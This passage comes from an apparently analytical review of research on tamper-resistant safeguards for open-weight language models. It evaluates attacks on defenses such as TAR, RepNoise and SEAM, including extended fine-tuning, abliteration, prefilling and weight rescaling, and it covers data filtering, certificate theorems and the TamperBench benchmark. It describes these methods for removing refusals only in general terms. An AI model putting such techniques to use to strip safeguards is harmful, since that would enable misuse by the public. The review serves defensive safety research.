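Qi and colleagues consulted the RepNoise and TAR teams during the study to confirm that they had reproduced the methods correctly, which makes it less likely that the breaks came from errors in the reproduction. They also reported their main results on the second checkpoint at the TAR team's request, so the successful attacks with new seeds, the standard trainer and the gentler start were all on the corrected model. Fixing the contamination had removed the weakness to prompt formats, but the model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning.

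### Side effects of the defense

The second checkpoint had a new problem with fluency. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic biology questions with the help of GPT-4o and checked by hand that none would be useful for making weapons. They measured the fluency of the answers by perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, using GPT-2, a small older model. The average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model and 5.0 for the first TAR checkpoint, but 16.4 for the second. Asked "What is microbiology?", the second checkpoint produced a jumble of code fragments and unrelated words in several languages.

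The damage extended far beyond biology. Qi and colleagues tested both checkpoints on a wider set of benchmarks than the TAR team had used. The results below are percentages, and a higher score is worse on the last two tests.

| Test | Undefended model | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
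| Harder math (MATH) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

The TAR team had measured this model's general abilities with MMLU, where a model only has to pick a letter. GSM8K requires several lines of written reasoning that end with a number. A model that can still choose sensibly among four letters but soon drifts into gibberish when it writes will do tolerably on MMLU and fail GSM8K almost completely. The sample answers that Qi and colleagues published look very much like the output of such a model.

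Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without the opening marker at the start of the prompt and kept the better result. This favored TAR, whose checkpoints were very sensitive to the marker. With the marker, the second checkpoint scored 0.1% on GSM8K and 0% on the programming test, while the undefended model scored about the same either way.

The last two rows of the table, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI, are more worrying for a safety method. Both benchmarks contain many kinds of harmful requests, and the first TAR checkpoint answered more than half of those in SORRY-Bench. Qi and colleagues think the defense training may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training. Someone who didn't intend to tamper could therefore download a model with less biosecurity knowledge that was more willing to help with other kinds of harm.

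These results contradict Tamirisa and colleagues' claim to have preserved the model's general capabilities, which was part of their definition of success. They have no bearing on whether an attacker can remove the safeguard. In Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, the model lost 12 points on general knowledge, but that loss didn't indicate that it could barely do arithmetic problems anymore.

The side effects also leave a gap in the evidence on the TAR breaks, because an attacker needs a competent model. Qi and colleagues report WMDP scores for the attacked TAR models, and a score above 60% shows that a model can pick out correct answers to hard questions. They don't report whether the attacks also restored the models' ability to write coherent explanations. There is less doubt about RepNoise because its harmfulness scores came from written answers.

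### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues first posted the TAR paper on 1 August 2024 and last revised the preprint on 10 February 2025. In the ICLR 2025 version, they changed "thousands of steps" in the 2024 abstract to "hundreds of steps". They cut their example of a reasonable attack budget from 1,000–5,000 steps to 500, and the number of biosecurity attacks from 28 to 26. In 2024 they had written that their results showed tamper resistance to be "a tractable problem", but they now wrote more modestly that "progress on tamper-resistance is possible". They also added a sentence to the threat model that excluded attackers who rely on adversarial prompts.

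The main text doesn't explain the smaller number of steps. Qi and colleagues may have influenced it, since their paper is in the reference list and Tamirisa and colleagues thank five of them for useful discussions. The TAR team had also replaced its checkpoint and gone through peer review in the meantime, and either could have led it to run new tests. We can't tell from the order of events which of these mattered.

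The test results changed along with the wording. In the ICLR version, the TAR model scored 28.1% on the biosecurity questions before the attacks and 35.2% on average afterward, up from 24.0% and 31.3% in the earlier version. Qi and colleagues had measured the same 24.0% for the first checkpoint and 28.1% for the second, so the revised figures probably come from the second. The new attacks were shorter but seem to have been somewhat stronger on average. They brought the four other methods in the comparison to between 61% and 66%, whereas the earlier attacks had brought them to between 57% and 60%.

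Tamirisa and colleagues again published the score for each attack, averaged over three seeds. Eighteen of the 26 biosecurity attacks left the TAR model's score at 30% or below, a far better result than any other method achieved. Two attacks brought it to the low 40s, and the remaining six to between 52% and 68%. The attacks ran for 500 steps by default. In the revised abstract, they still write that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards" after hundreds of steps, but their own results for these six attacks contradict that.

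The defense held up better on the other two subjects. No attack raised the chemical version above 38% or the cybersecurity version above 36%, compared with about 48% and 46% for the undefended model. Qi and colleagues had no checkpoints of these two versions to attack.

Qi and colleagues' own attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, twice the revised budget. The attacks contradict the 2024 claim, but they don't show how many would have succeeded within 500 steps.

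## Longer attacks and attacks that do not train the model

Qi and colleagues mostly repeated the original attacks with a different seed, trainer or schedule. In May 2026, two other groups posted studies that changed more. One ran a single attack for longer, and the other used attacks that involve no training.

### Seventy-two longer attacks

Once a defender publishes the weights, they can't change them, and an attacker can look at the weights before deciding how long to train. Zloczower and colleagues therefore argue that a durable defense can't depend on the defender having trained for longer than the attacker will. They follow older advice to test machine-learning defenses by lengthening the attack and checking that it does no better, since few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

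Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defenses in their survey: Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning (robust basin), Booster and CTRAP (look-ahead), and SDD (coupling trap). They applied each defense to four chat models with seven or eight billion weights (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr) and attacked each of the 24 resulting models at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs.

The attack always made three passes through the same 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, for a total of 27,000 examples counting repeats. That is nearly three times the largest attack in the original RepNoise tests but less than a tenth of the longest in TAR's, so an attacker could easily train for longer. At 21 points in each run, a classifier scored answers to 1,000 questions for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the researchers tested the model's general ability with 600 multiple-choice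 questions. They also ran the attack on the four undefended models.

In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. With Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model ended at 0.528, so the defenses made practically no difference by then.

The count of 72 out of 72 includes any rise in harmfulness, however small, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. It includes VAA's three runs on Zephyr, where harmfulness stayed low at every point measured. VAA on Zephyr might have passed under a fixed harm threshold, as Rosati and colleagues proposed. The comparison with the undefended model is better evidence, but the near-tie on Llama-3.1 covers only six runs. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most runs the defense delayed the return of harmful behavior but did not prevent it.

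In several runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, so those attacks didn't clearly succeed. Zloczower and colleagues may also have missed some of this loss of ability, because they measured ability only with multiple-choice questions, which had failed to show much of the damage to TAR.

Zloczower and colleagues used the same seed to train the defenses and to attack them, and the examples came in the same order on every pass. Testing with one seed can miss an attack that works only sometimes, as happened in the original RepNoise tests, but an attack that succeeds with one seed still shows that the defense can be broken. The limitation therefore casts more doubt on the finding that VAA survived than on the findings that other defenses failed.

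In an MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found similar variation with TAR. TAR made a model more resistant than one with no safeguard, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others.

An earlier version of the study by Zloczower and colleagues suggests that luck matters for VAA as well. It used a different attack and three seeds. With VAA on Qwen3, the share of harmful answers rose by an average of 24 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 29 points across the seeds.

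The attack in that earlier version trained for general ability as well as harm, which self-destruction defenses don't account for. Harmful answers rose by 20 to 74 points, depending on the defense and the model, while average scores on four general benchmarks never fell by more than two points. CTRAP is supposed to make an attacked model collapse, but harmful answers from its models rose by 23 to 38 points with no drop in their average scores.

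This comes close to the test that Wang and colleagues left to future work, but it covered CTRAP and SDD, not their own defense, SEAM. The earlier version also claimed that the same attack covers RepNoise, TAR and SEAM, without testing any of them. The six defenses in the longer runs include none of these three, nor any other defense that works by removing harmful information, as RepNoise does.

Zloczower and colleagues built the defended models themselves, using the original code where they could. They adapted SAM-unlearning to protect refusals, although its developers had designed it to remove knowledge about biological weapons. For four of the defenses, they chose the settings partly by the same ability questions they used in the results, so the models' ability at release may look slightly better than it was. I don't expect that any of this helped the attacker much, but a defense's developers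 could fairly object that their own version might have held longer.

A defender can't use the results to say how many steps a defense withstands, either. Each run followed a learning rate schedule planned for all three passes, so the model after one pass isn't the one an attacker would get by planning for only one pass.

### Two attacks that need no training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, question the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model something. A language model has usually absorbed much harmful knowledge before anyone adds a safeguard, so getting past its refusals may be enough. Kuo et al. tried two methods that other researchers had already described. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress refusals, without any training. Prefilling exploits the model's tendency to continue the text before it,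 and leaves the weights unchanged.

The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered harmfully, according to a classifier, on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None added | 13 | 20 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 |
| AdvBench | None added | 5 | 10 | 97 |
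| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 |
| HarmBench | None added | 7 | 11 | 97 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 |

Abliteration was a far stronger attack than prefilling. It left SEAM almost as harmful as the model with no added safeguard, but TAR kept much of its advantage on BeaverTails. Prefilling usually added less than ten points, though it took SEAM from 1% to 34% on a small Qwen model. TAR's advantage varied by model. On BeaverTails, abliteration succeeded against it 16% of the time on a small Llama model and 76% of the time on a small Gemma model.

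The abliteration figures depend on a generous scoring rule. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 variants of the attack on each question and counted a success if any of them produced a harmful answer. The 73% against SEAM is therefore not the success rate of any single altered model. They also tested smaller numbers of variants, drawn at random, with these results on BeaverTails:

| Variants tried | SEAM (%) | TAR (%) |
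|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 26 | 15 |
| 20 | 39 | 19 |
| All 96 | 73 | 26 |

A randomly chosen variant did hardly better than no attack. But an attacker wouldn't choose at random, and these averages don't show how good the best variant is. At 4% per variant, about four of the 96 succeed on a typical SEAM question, or about five on each question where at least one variant succeeded. If the same five worked every time, an attacker could find one of them with a few trial questions and use that single model to answer most of the others. If different variants worked on different questions, the attacker would have to ask dozens of altered models each question and sort through the answers. Kuo and colleagues mention that abliteration is highly sensitive to which part of the model it targets, so the successes probably cluster in a few good variants.

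Trying 96 variants also gives the classifier 96 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly called a safe answer harmful once in 200 times, and its errors were independent, 96 safe answers would produce at least one false alarm on 38% of the questions. The errors are probably not independent, because a classifier that misjudges one answer to a question is likely to misjudge others, so the effect should be smaller. Still, the table compares one answer from the unattacked model with the worst of 96 from the attacked one. A fairer control would be to ask the unattacked model each question 96 times.

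Some of the figures for TAR contradict each other. In the main results, abliteration has a 33% success rate against TAR on HarmBench, but in the test with fewer variants, the rate is 77% for all 96 variants and 66% for 20 chosen at random. A search of 20 variants can't beat a search of all 96 on the same model and questions, so at least one figure must be wrong or come from a different setup. The revised version, dated 6 October 2026, still contains both sets of figures.

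The contradiction matters because the unattacked TAR model already answered 29% of these questions harmfully. A rate of 33% would mean abliteration barely affected TAR, while 77% would mean TAR largely failed. Smaller disagreements include the abliteration result for SEAM on the smallest Llama model, which appears as 23%, 38% and 43% across the two versions. The BeaverTails figures for the eight-billion-weight model, 73% for SEAM and 26% for TAR, are the same wherever they appear, so they are safer to rely on.

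Kuo and colleagues summarize their results as a rise from below 10% to a range of 16% to 96%, though TAR started at 29% on HarmBench. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, an abstract for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gives the top of the range as 97%, which only the model with no added safeguard reached in the main results. The abstract describes the same two attacks and the same three sets of questions, so it almost certainly reports the same study and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

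The models that Kuo and colleagues attacked may not represent the published defenses. Qi and colleagues had attacked checkpoints that the defenders released, but Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of TAR and SEAM. Their TAR training simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original. Shorter simulations had given TAR less protection against fine-tuning, so their version may have been weaker than the original, though it is unclear whether that affects abliteration. They trained SEAM on the same data as TAR to make the comparison consistent. Before the attack, both models refused most harmful questions, except that TAR refused only 29% on HarmBench, so the training had at least produced working refusals.

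It is also hard to tell how useful the attacked models were. Kuo and colleagues measured the safeguarded models' usefulness before the attack. SEAM did about as well as the original model, and TAR did slightly worse and refused 2.4% of harmless instructions, up from 0.1%. But abliteration could damage a model further, and with 96 variants there is no single attacked model to measure. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for tampering attacks, limits how much ability a model may lose in an attack, because otherwise a model can look harmful on refusal tests while being of little use to an attacker.

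Kuo and colleagues suggest that TAR resists abliteration because its activations keep harmful and harmless requests further apart. They found that TAR, SEAM and the original model ranked in the same order on separation and resistance, but a comparison of only three models is weak evidence. TAR's better results could also reflect a loss of fluency in the abliterated model, which would lead it to give fewer answers that a classifier recognizes as harmful.

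*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, also at ICML 2026, provides some support from a different set of models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small model called SafeLM whose developers had built safety into its initial training, and a one-billion-weight Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Prefilling combined with malicious instructions, and a method that suppresses refusals inside the model, both substantially increased the rate of harmful answers. The abstract doesn't say how large the increase was, but it does extend the finding to SafeLM. The paper recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

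### A repair for abliteration

Kuo and colleagues also propose a repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It trains a model against simulated abliteration, much as TAR trains one against simulated fine-tuning, and developers can add it to an existing defense. On a one-billion-weight Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR.

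Oddly, the model with ART alone resisted abliteration better than the models that combined ART with an older defense, so SEAM and TAR seem to have added nothing on this test. Against abliteration and prefilling together, TAR with ART did best, at 56%, while the other two combinations ended at 67% and 68%.

Kuo and colleagues are modest about these results. Their revised abstract describes reductions of 10% to 20%, and they acknowledge that no defense they tested brought the attacks' success rate back down to that of an unattacked model. They also tested ART against the kind of attack used in its training. RepNoise and TAR first looked strong in the same kind of test. An attacker who knows about ART could look for a way to suppress refusals that the simulation doesn't cover.

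### Whether these failures are breaks

Kuo and colleagues describe TAR and SEAM as defenses specifically against fine-tuning. Abliteration succeeds against SEAM, but this isn't a break because Wang and colleagues never claimed that SEAM would resist it.

TAR is harder to classify because its developers described the problem more broadly than the solution. Tamirisa and colleagues write in their abstract that existing safeguards can't withstand "tampering attacks that modify model weights", and abliteration modifies weights. In an October 2024 talk on the work, co-author Mantas Mazeika said that weight tampering includes any attack that perturbs or edits the weights. But the abstract claims only that TAR's safeguards survive a number of steps of fine-tuning. Abliteration is therefore inside the threat model according to the stated problem but outside it according to the stated result.

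Even if abliteration counts, it refutes very little, because Kuo and colleagues tested their own copy of the kind of TAR model that protects refusals, for which the TAR team had reported only a marginal benefit. Prefilling is outside the claim either way, since it changes no weights and the ICLR version of the TAR paper excludes attackers who rely on adversarial prompts.

Researchers also disagree about what tampering is. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) defines it as changing a model's weights or activations, and *TamperBench* uses a similar definition. Under these definitions, abliteration is tampering but prefilling is not. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* includes manipulated prompts as well. A developer who reads that a model is "tamper-resistant" therefore has to check which definition the paper uses.

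Longer attacks may also go beyond what a paper claimed its defense could withstand. Some of the methods that Zloczower and colleagues surveyed come from research on fine-tuning services, where the company running the model also controls later training. The papers proposing those methods may never have claimed to protect weights in an attacker's hands. If a paper claims to protect open weights only up to a stated budget, a failure beyond that budget is outside its claim too. If it states no budget, continued training of any length would be a fair test.

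I think the narrow rule is still worth keeping. Without it, a researcher who honestly states the limits of a partial defense would see it called broken as soon as someone used an attack the paper had said it couldn't stop. But the rule also lets defenders avoid refutation by claiming less. The TAR team made its paper more accurate by excluding adversarial prompts from the threat model, but this did not make the models harder to misuse.

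For a decision about releasing a model, what counts is the cheapest attack that works. If C is the attacker's cost,

C = min(C_fine-tuning, C_abliteration, C_prefilling, …),

where each term is the cost of getting a harmful and still capable model by that method. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defense raises the cost of fine-tuning from $10 to $1,000, while abliteration costs $5. The paper's claim is true, but the attacker still pays $5, as they would have done without the defense. A developer who relied on the claim would have gained nothing in security.

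This argument applies mainly to safeguards that work by refusal. Abliteration and prefilling can only bring out what a model already knows. Kuo and colleagues tested whether models would answer harmful requests, and concluded that robust safety for open-weight models will require eliminating harmful knowledge. If a defense really had removed a model's knowledge of biological weapons, suppressing its refusals would only make it more willing to give wrong answers.

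## Theory and the dispute over filtering training data

A developer can try to keep harmful knowledge out of a model by filtering the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns, instead of removing that knowledge from the finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained on filtered data resisted much longer attacks than models given safeguards after pretraining. In October 2026, another group challenged that result with a theorem and an experiment on the same models.

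### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. To filter the training data, they compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms typical of research related to biological threats and flagged documents that contained at least two of them. The strong filter discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in a shorter final stage. The baseline was a model trained on the unfiltered data.

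O'Brien and colleagues also found that the WMDP biology questions are easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer options. They therefore dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered model 34.7%. The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered model on general benchmarks.

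In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 305 million tokens of scientific text about biological-threat topics, over 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times per model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. They report that filtering resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier methods. Their comparison models used circuit breaking, which is applied after training and scrambles a model's activations on harmful text. Its aim is similar to RepNoise's. They left out TAR because training it was compute-intensive and delicate, and because others had already found it weak.

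Like Qi and colleagues, they also fine-tuned the models on harmless text, in this case from Wikipedia, to see whether hidden knowledge would return. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change, as one would expect if those models had little hidden knowledge.

### How far the long attack reaches

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with those in ten earlier papers, none of which had gone beyond 3,000 steps. They claim that their attack used the most steps, the most distinct examples and the most examples processed in total. The last claim depends on which version of the TAR paper one counts. The ICLR version describes attacks of 500 steps, but the 2024 version included attacks that processed 320,000 examples, twice the 160,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. Examples vary in length, so the *Deep Ignorance* attack may still have used the most text.

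The comparison also lists how long each attack ran, which may be longer than it needed to. Some of the earlier attacks succeeded well before they ended, so their short runs partly reflect how weak the defenses were.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number in absolute terms, since running more would cost an attacker little. They think an attacker might have more trouble finding good training data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and contain only fairly harmless material. But they acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort it would take to make a truly dangerous dataset, or how well fine-tuning on it would work.

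Filtering also fails if the attacker can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no model resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with the abstract.

Filtering also doesn't seem to work for behavior that requires no specialized knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked a smaller model that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than its unfiltered counterpart, and more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful answers. Their explanation is that a model needs particular documents to learn virology but can learn to be rude or compliant from almost any text.

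The models were also modest and had no chat training, and the unfiltered model scored far below Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same biology questions. A stronger model might learn more from the documents that a filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues expect that other attacks could extract more from their models, so they treat their results only as a lower bound on the worst case.

### Recovery time and certificates

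Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, ask whether removing information could ever guarantee resistance. They define recovery time as the number of updates, or training steps, an attack needs to reduce its average loss on the attack data to a chosen threshold. A certificate is a lower bound on recovery time, calculated from a property of the released model, that holds for every attack in a stated family. If a model has a certificate of 1,000 updates, even the fastest attack in the family needs at least 1,000, which an average over 28 attacks cannot guarantee.

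The theory concerns mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. With complete filtering, the weights contain no information about the excluded documents. Unlearning methods aim instead for activations that reveal nothing about the correct answers.

Neither kind of information determines how fast a model learns, because different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. For example, if a model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, its outputs depend only on the product ab, so a = b = 1 gives the same outputs as a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. The second version therefore starts learning about fifty times as fast, even though both give identical answers before the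 attack.

Rosati and colleagues call such a change of weights a reparameterization. Let γ be the information measured at release, B(γ) a certificate calculated from it, and τ(θ′) the recovery time from weights θ′. Then

B(γ) ≤ min τ(θ′),

where the minimum is over every θ′ that produces the same outputs and can be reached by the permitted rescalings. All these versions have the same γ and so receive the same certificate, which must be true even of the fastest. The certificate could still be useful if every version learned slowly.

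To show that this doesn't hold in general, they construct a model with a single weight, a. The input is +1 or −1, the correct answer equals the input, and the model outputs a times the input. The model is released with a = 0, so it always outputs zero, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so one gradient step of size 1 moves a to 1 and the loss to zero. A certificate based on zero information therefore can't guarantee more than one update, which any attack with something to recover needs anyway.

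The example is artificial, since the input already contains the answer, but something similar can happen in a filtered language model. A model with no information about the excluded documents can still know something about the subject, because ordinary biology texts may have taught it most of what it needs to learn the rest quickly.

The order of training also affects how long recovery takes. In another small example, a model sees one harmful item and then many harmless ones. Each harmless update shrinks the harmful item's effect, so recovery takes longer if the item came early, although it can still be recovered exactly from the final weights. The theorem doesn't require the fastest version to be easy to find, but in some real models it is.

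### The rescaled filtered model

Rosati and colleagues tested this on the unfiltered and strongly filtered *Deep Ignorance* models. They rescaled some weights in a way that leaves the outputs unchanged and requires no training or data. They then fine-tuned each version on 1,172 WMDP biology questions for 293 updates and tested it on 100 others. The results are averages over three seeds.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions (%) | Accuracy on held-out questions (%) | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions |
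|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn quickly | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |

In their introduction, they describe the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* as "simply artifacts of the parameterization". On the training questions, the rescaled filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one, which fits this claim, but a model can do well on those questions by memorizing them. On the held-out questions, rescaling reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0, removing about three-fifths of the filtered model's apparent disadvantage.

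Even the remaining gap is uncertain. With 100 questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points. The three seeds changed only the order of the training data and used the same held-out questions, so averaging over them doesn't remove this error. The true gap could be zero, or larger than expected from the original study of these models.

A bigger problem is that Rosati and colleagues never tried to speed up the unfiltered model. Under their own theory, robust resistance depends on the fastest version an attacker can reach, so a fair test would compare the fastest filtered version with the fastest unfiltered one. If the same kind of rescaling also sped up the unfiltered model, the gap might reappear. They did slow the unfiltered model down, which shows that a model can look resistant without filtering, but an attacker who knew about this change could reverse it.

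The test also used only one optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), one learning rate and one short budget. The appendix reports other optimizers and budgets, but on much smaller models. In the most relevant of these experiments, which used one seed, rescaling cut the recovery time of a small unlearned model from 280 updates to 25. Rosati and colleagues tried three learning rates, and both versions recovered fastest at the highest. An even higher rate might have helped the slower version more and narrowed the difference.

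For a model with a single trainable matrix, changing the learning rate provably cancels the effect of rescaling exactly. In a full language model, one learning rate can't compensate for every rescaling, but tuning it separately for each model would still show how much of the speedup an attacker could get without rescaling.

Rosati and colleagues' training data also makes it less clear what the filtered model learned. They trained on benchmark questions, which could teach a model which kinds of answers tend to be correct, and drew their test from the full set. O'Brien and colleagues attacked with scientific text and removed the easily guessed questions from their test. The rescaled filtered model's 54.0% is within the range that other models reached without seeing the questions, so it is weak evidence of biological knowledge. Repeating the test on the 868 harder questions would help settle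 what the model learned.

The experiment does show that an attacker can sometimes speed up fine-tuning on a filtered model with little effort, which O'Brien and colleagues had not tested. If the higher score reflects real knowledge, it could count as a break, since the rescaled model slightly exceeded the 52.8% that the unfiltered model scored on the full benchmark before any attack. But the test lasted 293 updates, so it doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps of training on scientific text. Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to "these runs and budget" and write that the theorem concerns certification, not whether filtering is useful. Their evidence supports that narrower conclusion much better than it supports the word "artifacts".

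### Filtering out medicine

Two studies provide separate evidence, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Both measured how much medical text a filtered model needed to train on before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Both also tuned the learning rate for each model, because a single shared rate could have favored one of them.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes activations on the unwanted subject toward a random vector. A 1.8-billion-weight model trained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as one treated with RMU. When they instead filtered individual tokens, replacing medical words and phrases with a placeholder throughout the training data, recovery took 13 times as many tokens as with RMU.

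In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found even less resistance in absolute terms. Their filtered model, with about one billion weights, caught up after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. When they added occasional updates during pretraining that made the model worse at predicting medical documents, it needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about twenty times as many but still only 0.01% of the pretraining text.

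These figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they measure an easier task. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough to answer expert questions. The models were also smaller, and medicine is a much broader subject than biological threats, so more of it may get past a filter. Still, the studies suggest that removing documents has a smaller advantage than the *Deep Ignorance* result alone would imply, and that the details of filtering matter a good deal.

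### Defenders who became critics

Domenic Rosati, the first author of the October paper, also led the work on RepNoise. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026) had already retested RepNoise, TAR and other methods, using versions built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At four of the five learning rates tested, attacks raised the RepNoise model's WMDP biology score from 32.5% to over 60% in 30 to 40 steps. TAR lasted longer, at 66 to 126 steps, but still well short of the 500-step budget in the ICLR version of its paper. At the lowest learning rate, neither model reached 60% within 510 steps. RepNoise was originally meant to prevent harmful answers, so its failure here is outside the original claim.

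The February paper also proposed a defense called SpecDef and then explained how to defeat it. SpecDef rescales a model so that its outputs stay the same but fine-tuning becomes very slow. The rescaling increases curvature, which is how sharply the gradient changes as the weights move, and this forces an attacker to take smaller steps, and so more of them. Rosati and colleagues proved that SpecDef slows ordinary training, but also that an attacker who knows enough about a defense of this kind can restore fast training with an amount of work that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. The October paper uses the same fact, that models with the same outputs can learn at different speeds, against other people's defenses.

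Other researchers have also moved between building defenses and attacking them. Peter Henderson led a 2023 paper on self-destructing models, an early attempt at tamper resistance, before joining Qi and colleagues in attacking RepNoise and TAR. Stephen Casper worked on defenses, then worked with Rosati on a study of tampering attacks, and later co-led *Deep Ignorance*.

People who build defenses make good critics of them because they know where such methods tend to be fragile. Rosati's criticism of RepNoise is also more believable because it goes against his own earlier work. His criticism of filtering, however, supports his group's current work on controlling how models learn, since the October paper concludes that a guarantee must constrain how they learn. This doesn't make the theorem less valid, but it is a good reason for an outside team to repeat the experiment. Because many of the same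 people build and attack defenses, several failed attacks may also be less independent than the number of papers suggests.

### What a theorem can settle

A theorem can show that every attack in a stated family would fail, if its assumptions hold, which no number of failed attacks can show. It can also rule out an entire approach at once. The one-weight example means that no number of failed attacks on filtered models could justify a general certificate based only on missing information. The February result also covers a broad class of defenses, including ones that nobody has published yet.

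But a developer can't use the theorem to predict how long a particular filtered model would withstand an attack. A model with one weight can recover in one step, while one with 6.9 billion weights takes thousands, and the theorem is consistent with both. Somebody has to attack the model to find out. A successful attack can also refute a specific claim without any theory of why the defense failed, as Qi and colleagues' repeated runs did for TAR.

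Proving that a real model is resistant is harder than proving that an attack works. Rosati and colleagues give conditions under which gradient descent is guaranteed to recover a capability within a certain number of steps. Certifying resistance requires the opposite bound, a limit on how much progress any permitted attack can make throughout its training. Measurements of the released model aren't enough to establish that limit, because the quantities that control learning speed change during training.

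The result would also cover only the stated family of attacks. For instance, a certificate that counts updates doesn't count the work of preparing the weights beforehand, and a proof about fine-tuning wouldn't show that a filtered model is safe from someone who puts the missing information in the prompt.

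## Common benchmarks for many defenses at once

The attacks described so far used different models, data and measures of harm, which makes their results hard to compare. If SEAM withstands one team's attack and TAR fails against another's, the different results may be due more to the attacks than to the defenses. A benchmark applies the same attacks and scoring rules to every model, so anyone can compare a defense with other defenses and with an undefended model.

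### Nine attacks on every model

*TamperBench*, posted in February 2026 by a team from the University of Waterloo, the research organization FAR.AI and elsewhere, covers 21 open-weight models. Sixteen are ordinary models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The other five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defenses, for which the team used weights released by the defenses' developers.

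Six of the nine attacks fine-tune a model on harmful examples, and three of those six add wording that gives the model a pretext for answering. Two others fine-tune it on harmless text, as an ordinary user might. The last disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing any weights.

An attack can fail because the attacker chose poor settings, so a search program makes 40 attempts at each fine-tuning attack on each model and uses the earlier results to choose later settings. The attack on representations needed too much compute to search, so it always ran with the same settings. The program discards any attempt that lowers the model's score by more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test with ten options per question, and keeps the most harmful of the rest. Each attempt produces a single model that answers all the test questions, so a high score belongs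 to a model an attacker could keep. That was less clear when Kuo and colleagues counted the best of 96 variants separately for each question.

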